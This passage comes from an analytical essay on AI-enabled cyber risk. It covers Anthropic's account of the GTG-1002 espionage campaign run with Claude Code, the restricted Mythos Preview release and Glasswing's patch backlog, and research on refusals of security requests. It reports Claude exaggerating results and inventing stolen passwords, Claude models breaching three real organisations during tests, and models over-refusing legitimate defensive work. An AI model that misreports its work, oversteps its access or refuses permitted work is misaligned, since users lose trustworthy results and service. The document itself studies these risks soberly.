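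The record can reasonably be read in two ways. People who believe that networks will stay separate enough, and that specialists can repair them quickly enough, will expect even a very large attack to cause costly but temporary disruption. Those who give more weight to shared software and attacks on physical equipment will expect the worst case to be far worse than NotPetya. The first view better fits the attacks seen so far, while the second concerns a kind of attack that has not yet happened. The engineered pandemic that Amodei fears has not happened either.

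### Thresholds that count expected harm

Developers could compare these possibilities more systematically. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that many existing cyber thresholds rely only on tests of ability or narrow scenarios, and have little connection to evidence of actual harm. They want quantitative thresholds that mark where a risk becomes intolerable.

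They propose building the estimates with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors, such as an attacker's skill or the quality of a victim's defences, with probabilities for how each factor affects the others. New evidence about one factor updates the estimates for the rest. An AI model's test results become one input, alongside evidence about what attackers are doing and what their attacks cost.

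Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the method on phishing, in which attackers use messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. AI can make the messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim and send far more of them, but it can also help defenders detect them. A developer could estimate each effect separately and then calculate how much total losses would rise, even if no single message did much damage.

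The method's results depend on the probabilities people put in, and for rare catastrophes those may be little better than guesses. But it would require a developer to write down how likely it thought a disaster was and how much ordinary crime it expected its model to cause. Amodei's argument gives neither figure, so it supports putting biology first but doesn't show how much lower a priority cyber risk should be.

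## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude and the argument from existing attack tools

Attackers can already download scanners that look for weak points in a computer network, buy ready-made attack software, or pay a criminal service to do part of the job. Some developers and security researchers have argued that an AI model therefore adds little to what attackers can do. If they are right, a company that stops its model from helping hackers makes the model less useful without preventing many attacks.

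### Who has made the argument

OpenAI made the argument from existing attack tools most clearly in February 2024, after closing accounts linked to five hacking groups that it associated with China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to look things up, translate documents, find errors in code and do simple programming. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work beyond what public tools without AI could already do. Earlier tests with outside security experts had suggested the same. Virtualization Review (2024) reported that Microsoft, which investigated the groups with OpenAI, had not yet seen any particularly novel AI-enabled attack.

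Google's threat intelligence team reached a similar view in January 2025, when it found government-linked hackers from more than 20 countries using Gemini. According to TechTarget, the team compared AI's value to skilled attackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two established programs for testing and attacking networks. Less skilled attackers could use AI to learn and to build tools more quickly. The team wrote that AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume", which is a reason to worry even if none of their techniques are new.

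These findings were about the models of the time, and neither developer has publicly said it left cyber protections off in 2025 because of them. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent below High because of its test scores, and Anthropic said it didn't yet know where to set a cyber threshold. But the argument is part of OpenAI's framework, under which the company tracks a risk only if it is "net new" compared with existing tools.

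### What Anthropic says happened

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run with Claude Code, its programming agent. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

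Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including studying the targets' networks, finding and exploiting weak points, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from reconnaissance to attack.

| Task | Claude's time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
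| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing programs. It wrote code mainly to connect them to Claude and keep track of the work, not to create new ways of attacking.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

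Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse. Its safety policy still had no cyber threshold and did not require any further action.

### Doubts about the report

Security researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that other organisations can look for the same intruders. Anthropic published none and didn't name the open-source tools used in the campaign. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted one specialist who said that little of the information could be verified. The site also pointed out that attackers could easily obtain software for automating security tools with AI.

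Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so LeCun also had an interest in the outcome. His accusation is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that the company's account of the campaign was false.

Other critics accepted that a campaign had taken place but questioned how much of it the model had run. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes three academics. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to believe. She thought the campaign looked more like advanced automation under human direction, and that existing software and scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University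 found parts of the story convincing, including the model's errors and the small number of successes, but suspected that Anthropic had overstated the model's autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was worried by how far the AI had organised them.

The 80 to 90% figure deserves caution because Anthropic worked it out from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and outsiders don't have the records to repeat the calculation. The figure also covers only tactical work, so it leaves out choosing the targets and deciding what the campaign was for.

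Two independent reports give some support to the broader claim that state hackers had begun to run operations this way, though neither confirms Anthropic's percentage. In October 2025 the security company Volexity published technical evidence that a group believed to be linked to China was using language models in its attacks. It based this partly on the pace of the campaigns and on decisions that made no sense for a human attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes another suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents could switch between tools and check possible weaknesses with little human oversight.

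### Skill and scale

A model can give people uplift in skill, by letting them do something they couldn't do before, or uplift in scale, by letting those who already have the skill do more of the same work. The argument from existing tools is much stronger against claims of uplift in skill than against claims of uplift in scale. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced, professional group using ordinary tools, so its campaign is mainly evidence of uplift in scale.

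A later analysis by Anthropic staff supports this reading. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used a public catalogue of attack techniques to compare accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, and dozens of accounts rated medium risk each used about as many. They still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because it had set Claude up to link many stages of an attack and choose the next step itself.

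Anthropic estimated that people did 10 to 20% of the work and Claude did the rest. With that division of work, the same staff could run at most roughly five to ten times as many operations as they could without AI, so 30 operations would take them as much work as three to six would otherwise. The real gain was probably smaller, since somebody had to build the system and some of Claude's work was wasted.

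Few of the 30 attacks succeeded, but a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little human effort. If the "handful" of successes was five, a team with only enough time to attack six targets by hand would have had to break into five of them to do as well.

The upper end of Anthropic's estimate also comes close to the tenfold saving on high-impact attacks that Google DeepMind's cyber uplift threshold required until September 2025. The comparison is loose, because Google's baseline already included the AI tools of 2024, and a few cases of espionage may not count as high impact. Still, a model could have come close to that threshold by saving labour, without inventing anything.

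In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic had worried that AI could help elite attackers operate on a larger scale. If Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is accurate, the campaign fits that description well, though the known damage fell far short of the disasters the company had in mind.

OpenAI's "net new" condition is harder to apply. A government could have carried out the same 30 attacks with 2021 tools if it had hired enough people, so in one sense the campaign added nothing new. But with no more staff than the campaign used, it might have managed only a few. OpenAI's High threshold covers the removal of bottlenecks to large-scale operations, and a shortage of skilled staff is one of those bottlenecks, so the comparison that holds staff constant fits OpenAI's definition better.

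Mitrokotsa's point about existing scripts is a more serious challenge, since attackers automated their work long before language models. NotPetya spread through whole companies without human help, but it followed the same instructions wherever it went. A script can copy a database quickly, but someone usually has to work out what is in it. According to Anthropic, Claude explored unfamiliar networks and read stolen files to decide which were valuable.

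This adaptability could also weaken existing defences. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article by Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Georgetown University centre. Lohn thinks the deeper threat comes from large-scale attackers who adapt, not from new tools. He expects them to undermine defence in depth, the practice of protecting a system with several layers so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. Extra layers help partly by slowing attackers down, and that delay matters less when a model can work on many targets at once.

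The campaign is much weaker evidence of uplift in skill. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks of this kind, but GTG-1002 was not such a group. It had to build the system around Claude and recognise when the model was wrong, which a beginner might not manage. The extortion of 17 organisations described by Jackson and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the criminal had limited technical skill.

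### The biology version: "it's all on Google"

Sceptics made almost the same argument about biological weapons when Anthropic began to warn about them in 2023, saying that all the necessary information was already on Google. Amodei rejected this in his January 2026 essay, writing that anyone can look up a genome, but that certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how were never available through a search engine. He thought that by the end of 2023 models were clearly adding something for some of the steps.

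He also expects that a model could guide a person of average ability through a process lasting weeks or months and help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. A search engine can't do that, even if every fact is public. Anthropic had designed its ASL-3 protections to prevent this kind of help.

According to Amodei, sceptics then objected instead that models offered theoretical knowledge but couldn't help somebody through the whole process. He answered that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The planning trial for Claude Opus 4 couldn't show that, because a written plan that scores twice as high won't necessarily succeed twice as often.

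Some researchers have tested the "already on Google" objection more directly by comparing novices who had a model with novices who had no AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) made this comparison on computer-based tasks and found evidence of uplift. The result counts against the claim that models add nothing to public information, but it does not show whether novices could do the laboratory work, which a separate randomised trial examined.

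### Whether Amodei's answer applies to cyber

The point about missing steps applies least well to cyber. A published attack program may be ready to run, and an attacker can copy it for free and practise on a private computer. Someone trying to make a pathogen from a published genome still needs materials and a laboratory. Public resources therefore take a hacker further than a would-be bioterrorist, so on this point the sceptics have a better case in cyber than in biology.

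Cyberattacks require practical know-how, as biological weapons do. A beginner with a vulnerability scanner still has to learn which of its hundreds of results to follow up and what to do when an attack fails. A model can explain this, just as Amodei fears it could explain a laboratory problem.

Interactive help may be an even greater concern in cyber than in biology, because the model can do the work itself. A person has to carry out biological instructions by hand, and may do so badly, whereas people in the GTG-1002 campaign often had only to read Claude's findings and approve the next step. Anyone who accepts Amodei's reply to the Google objection should therefore hesitate to dismiss cyber risk just because attack tools are public.

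A better defence of treating the two risks differently is based on who already has the skill to cause harm. Amodei argues that in biology, the skill and the wish to kill seldom coincide. In cyber, thousands of criminals already have both the ability and the motive. Another novice hacker therefore adds to a large existing problem, while a newly capable bioterrorist could be the first to succeed. This supports putting skill uplift in biology first. It gives little reason to worry less about uplift in scale, because the many criminals who are already skilled could use a model to do more.

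Amodei himself doesn't use the argument from existing tools to explain why he gave cyber less attention.

### How far models had replaced skilled attackers by 2026

The most systematic evidence comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), which means it accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

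This suggests that less skilled people were getting dangerous help, but not that they could complete an attack. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and better detection may explain part of the increase. Most of the attackers still used Claude for preparation, with 69% using it to help develop tools or other attack capabilities. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into, and those 54 had higher scores on average.

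By September 2026 Anthropic was making a bolder claim. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. In one case, a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude against European political parties, news organisations and research institutes. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform.

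Another case shows why the claim needs qualifying. Anthropic traced an espionage operation against about 50 organisations to a Chinese-speaking group. Two of its operators were undergraduates, and the group found several zero-days in a major security product with Claude's help. But both students were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company, so they were hardly novices. The model may have helped them mainly by doing the work of a larger team.

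Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusual. None has a control group, so Anthropic can describe what an attacker did with Claude but can only estimate what the same person would have done without it. The evidence that small groups can now run large operations is therefore stronger than the evidence that a complete beginner can.

The claim that AI produces no new weapons has also become harder to defend. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) revised its view from January, reporting that attackers had begun to use malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026 the team described the first zero-day attack program that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. It inferred this from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. The program exploited a mistaken assumption in another program's logic, a type of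 flaw that conventional automated tools are poorly suited to finding.

The criminals had planned to use the program on a large scale, but Google helped the software's maker deal with the flaw and may have stopped them in time. The program worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so attackers could not break in with it alone. Google also found that attackers still used language models most often for research and troubleshooting, much as OpenAI had found in 2024.

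## Claude Mythos Preview and the argument from defensive value

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder intends to break in or to report it so that the program's owner can repair it. An attacker has to exploit the flaw against one target after another, while the owner can protect every user by repairing it and sending out an update. If an AI developer withholds this skill from everyone, the people who would have made the repairs go without it, and determined attackers may get it from another model. Restricting cyber capability could therefore make computers less safe.

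The same reasoning is much weaker in biology. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might also help a laboratory design a vaccine, but a vaccine can't be sent out like a software update. It has to be given to whole populations while the pathogen spreads by itself.

The argument from defensive value depends on three conditions in cyber. Defenders must get the skill no later than attackers do. They must also write patches and get people to install them before attackers can turn the flaws into working attacks. This is difficult because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw, and many users are slow to install it, as NotPetya's victims were. Finally, owners must be able to patch the affected systems. Some factory controllers and hospital machines run software that the maker no longer supports, or can't easily be switched off for an update.

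### How the balance changes as both sides improve

The offence-defence balance describes whether a given improvement in capability helps attackers or defenders more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, studied how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

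A small calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and the owner each independently have a chance *p* of finding any given flaw. If the owner repairs every flaw it finds before attackers can use it, attackers can use only the flaws they find and the owner misses. On average, there are 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) of these. If both sides improve from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 50%, the number rises from 9 to 25. At 90%, it falls back to 9, because the owner now misses only 10% of the flaws.

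This result assumes that the owner repairs every flaw it finds. If it repairs only a share *s* of them, the number left for attackers is 100 × *p* × (1 − *sp*). The table gives rounded results for three values of *s*.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Owner repairs all it finds | Owner repairs half | Owner repairs one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
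| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

The number of usable flaws stops rising when *p* reaches 1/(2*s*). If the owner repairs less than half of the flaws it finds, that value is above 100%, which *p* cannot reach, so every improvement in finding flaws gives attackers more flaws to use.

A model's skill at finding flaws can't settle which side it helps, because a head start for defenders also depends on repairs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its owner can find 90 of them while attackers can still find only 10. If the two sides find flaws independently, attackers are left with about one usable flaw when the owner repairs everything it finds, but about nine when it repairs one in eight. These numbers are only illustrative, since real attackers may need only one good flaw, and two sides using the same model will probably find many of the same ones.

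Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also warned in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that new AI capabilities could shift the cyber balance towards attackers.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Logan Graham of Anthropic described cybersecurity as a competition between offence and defence, and said the company wanted defenders to get these tools first (Fortune, 2026). At the time, Anthropic was adding new systems to detect misuse of Claude.

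On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, on terms that limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic explained in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it decided against a general release mainly because of the model's cyber ability. With little human direction, the model had found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases had built working demonstration attacks. Anthropic thought a general release could speed up attacks as well as defence.

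Anthropic could no longer learn much from capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that the company ran, on all ten attempts at each. The year before, Claude Opus 4 had solved just over half. But the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's online summary of the card's cyber results.

Tests on real software showed a clearer difference between the two models. In CyberGym, a model receives a rough description of a known flaw in an open-source project and must reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

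The difference was larger on a test that Anthropic built from Firefox 147, an old version of the browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in that version, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next one. Anthropic gave its models 50 types of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered and asked them to develop one into an attack. In 250 attempts, Mythos Preview gained full or partial control 84.0% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6.

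Two flaws accounted for almost all of the successful attacks. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, but full control in only 4.4%. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain attacks, so success did not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

The Firefox test shows why fast repairs matter. The older model could find the flaws but rarely exploit them. A few weeks after the fix, Anthropic had a model that could exploit some of them reliably. Users who had updated were safe from those flaws, but anyone still running the old version depended on attackers not having such a model.

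Outside testers saw a similar improvement. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, and no other leading model had done so. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small company networks on its own if security was weak, but their simulations lacked active defenders and many common security tools. The model failed a simulation involving industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These results probably understate its ability, since it kept improving as the testers let it work longer.

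This evidence was much stronger than what Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4, but it still didn't show how much more damage attackers would do with Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do to software, without waiting for evidence that real attackers had benefited.

### A restriction that the safety policy did not require

Anthropic made this decision outside its safety policy. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy still had no cyber threshold, so it could hardly have required the restriction on cyber grounds.

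Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains a table of four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A third covers sabotage by AI systems, and a fourth covers AI that could greatly accelerate research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The table has no row for cyber, although the 2025 policy had listed it for continuing assessment.

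Anthropic (2026) lists later revisions on its policy page, and none of the changes listed for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 adds a cyber threshold. Version 3.3, in force from 26 May until version 3.4 replaced it on 8 July, revised the threshold for new biological weapons. When Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, its tests under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It reported the cyber tests separately.

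A cyber threshold in version 3.0 would have worked differently from one in the 2025 policy. Anthropic no longer has to decide which AI Safety Level a new model requires. It now publishes regular reports on overall risk, and the policy's table separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because less careful competitors might overtake it. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known biological weapons, but it made no comparable promise for cyber.

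The policy's definition of catastrophe may help explain the omission. In the policy, Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. In its separate legal compliance framework, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage counts as a catastrophe. NotPetya would easily meet the legal definition but fall far short of the policy's.

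Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, issued five days before the Mythos announcement, clarified that the company was free to take measures the policy did not require, including pausing development. Anthropic used that freedom to restrict Mythos more tightly than OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had treated its model as High under its cyber threshold, while Anthropic had no such threshold, so a written threshold does not guarantee stricter protections.

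But Anthropic chose this restriction voluntarily and could lift it whenever it wanted. It had not said in advance how capable a model had to be before it would limit access, or what would have to change before it released such a model. Outsiders could see that it had been careful with Mythos Preview, but they had no rule for predicting how it would treat the next model.

Anthropic also handled the two risks differently for the model's selected users. It kept its real-time classifiers for biological weapons switched on and allowed exemptions only through access controls. It monitored cyber requests, including those for computer worms and working attacks, but didn't block them, because trusted defenders might need that help. It planned to block much more in a general release. Anthropic judged, though it was quite uncertain, that the risk from new biological weapons would remain low even with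 a general release, so this risk was not its reason for keeping the model from the public.

### What the first partners found

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

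Mozilla's experience most clearly supports the argument from defensive value. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla controls the code, employs people to repair it and can send updates directly to users. If Anthropic had given no one access to the model, Mozilla would probably have found far fewer of these flaws in that time.

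Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that suggests repairs, also used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

The totals for partners are hard to check. Anthropic gave few details because publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders then have to rely on a company that benefits from its model looking both powerful and useful. Security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought something was fishy about the data and called the lack of detail a big problem.

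### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security companies, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

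If the rest were similar, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That would be a remarkable number to find in a few months, but finding them did not make anyone safer until someone repaired the code.

Anthropic (2026) tracks this work on a public dashboard that covers flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security, recorded the figures for May.

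| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. By November about one reported flaw in eight had a known patch. That is well below half, the share at which better flaw-finding can start to favour defenders in the calculation above. The comparison is rough because some reports are false alarms and attackers may never find many of the real flaws.

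In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, some maintainers had made repairs without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation was reasonable then but can't account for the later figures. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) normally gives maintainers 90 days before the company publishes a flaw. By 2 November, all 1,596 reports made by 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39%.

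In May, some overloaded maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Anthropic estimated that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can't include unpatched flaws. At the time, only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported had a patch.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, and Anthropic cautions that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it. The share of affected computers protected from these flaws could therefore be much lower than 12%.

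### Whether the flaws mattered

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, drew a harsher conclusion from the same programme. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reports tracing 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year. Attackers were known to have exploited two of the 442.

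Garrity also examined Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, and counted 217 marked as fixed, compared with the 629 patches on the dashboard. Both figures are small compared with the number of possible flaws. But his comparison of the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is unfair to maintainers, because most of those findings had never reached them.

The number of flaws known to have been exploited may be low because many of them are of little use to attackers, as Garrity suspects. It would also be low if Anthropic kept the details private and defenders repaired the most dangerous flaws first, or if attackers exploited some flaws without anyone noticing. The figure gives no sign of a wave of attacks on flaws that Anthropic found, but it can't show how many attacks the programme prevented.

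Some reports were poor. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. He found that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and was undecided on nine.

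Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one comes from a single project whose maintainers had to check the reports themselves, while the other covers findings that specialists had reviewed. But Anthropic had increasingly sent maintainers unreviewed reports because its reviewers couldn't keep up. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check. This moves some of the checking from reviewers paid by Anthropic to maintainers who may be volunteers.

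More than a fifth of the entries in the ledger, 1,654 of 7,349, were duplicates. Garrity took this as a sign that others were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If he is right, the case for searching early is stronger, because attackers may find the same flaws too. It also means that the longer the flaws on a secret list go unrepaired, the more of them other people will find.

### A head start shorter than the repair period

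In May, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. It also said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It said it would make one generally available once it had developed far stronger protections.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced at the start of June that the programme would extend to about 150 more organisations. On 9 June, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which made models of this class available well beyond the original partners. Those partners had a head start of nine weeks. By then, a maintainer who had received a vulnerability report on the day Project Glasswing began would still have had almost four weeks left of the usual 90-day disclosure period.

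If Anthropic's safeguards worked, the wider release did not give attackers the full abilities of Mythos Preview, so defenders kept part of their advantage. Anthropic did not say in its May update how it would decide whether the safeguards were strong enough, and it released the new models less than three weeks later.

In September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models so far in cyber, and wrote that incidents during cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. In July it had disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Giving defenders access first does not prevent this kind of harm, which comes from the developer's own use of the model.

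Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If attackers can find flaws faster, waiting 90 days to disclose them may leave users exposed for too long. But a shorter deadline could hurt projects that can't write fixes in 90 days, since attackers would learn about the flaws sooner.

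### Defensive value as a reason to choose who gets access

Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned that defenders' use of similar capabilities might make stronger cyber protections unnecessary. In 2026, the company still believed these capabilities were useful for defense, but treated this as a reason to give defenders a restricted model first. This is a better use of the argument because selective access gives defenders the head start that the argument depends on, while a general release gives attackers the same tool on the same day.

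A drawback of selective access was that organisations outside the programme could not search their own code with the best model, though many of them presumably had staff who could have made repairs. Claude Security's customers show how quickly such companies can work. Organisations outside the programme could still use weaker public models, which Anthropic said could find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Open-source projects probably lost less, because most were short of people to check and repair flaws, and more reports would have added to their backlog.

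A critic could also object that Anthropic chose which defenders got the model. Large companies and important infrastructure projects are sensible places to start, since repairs there protect the most people. But hospitals and small firms may be slowest to install those repairs, and a model that finds flaws is little help to them if they depend on old equipment that nobody can update. They need replacement systems, backups and separate networks more than they need help finding flaws.

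None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong to release Claude Opus 4 without cyber restrictions in May 2025. That model was much worse than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, so withholding it would have prevented less harm and deprived defenders of less. A model too weak at hacking to be dangerous can't also be indispensable for finding the flaws hackers use. The argument from defensive value matters only when a model is good enough to help both attackers and defenders, and by then its developer has to decide whom to trust with it.

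## Security requests a model cannot easily refuse: filters and verified access in 2026

Developers find it hard to decide whom to trust because a request for security help rarely shows who is asking or why. When OpenAI introduced its scheme for vetting security users in February 2026, it gave the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". This might come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or a thief who has stolen it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) adds "how does this persistence mechanism work?" Persistence is an intruder's ability to keep access to a system. An analyst has to understand the mechanism to remove the intruder, but another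 intruder could learn from the same answer.

Much routine security work involves requests that a model cannot easily refuse. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission. Maintainers reproduce a flaw to confirm that it is real and that their repair works. Analysts have to describe an attack to write detection rules, which tell monitoring software what to look for. Far fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with producing a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can refuse nearly all of those requests and inconvenience few people.

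Linder and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, think a developer can't reliably work out a user's intent from a request. They found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its opening remarks. They propose judging requests by what the answer would do. A developer would estimate how much of an attack the answer completes, how much harm the attack could cause and how much expertise it normally takes. It would weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help.

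This method makes the trade-off explicit, but each company still has to decide how much risk to accept. It also assesses each request separately. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 espionage campaign carried out with Claude combined many requests that each contributed little, so developers also have to monitor what an account does over time.

### How often models refused defenders

Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI measured how often models refuse legitimate security work. They collected 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, a figure that includes polite deflections and vague answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta publishes, 6.6%.

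The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (changing its settings to make it more difficult to attack) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading activity logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The words may not be the whole cause, since riskier requests probably contain them more often.

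The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the statements about permission from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. A model can't check whether a student has permission, which is a good reason to give the claim little weight, but including it made refusal more likely.

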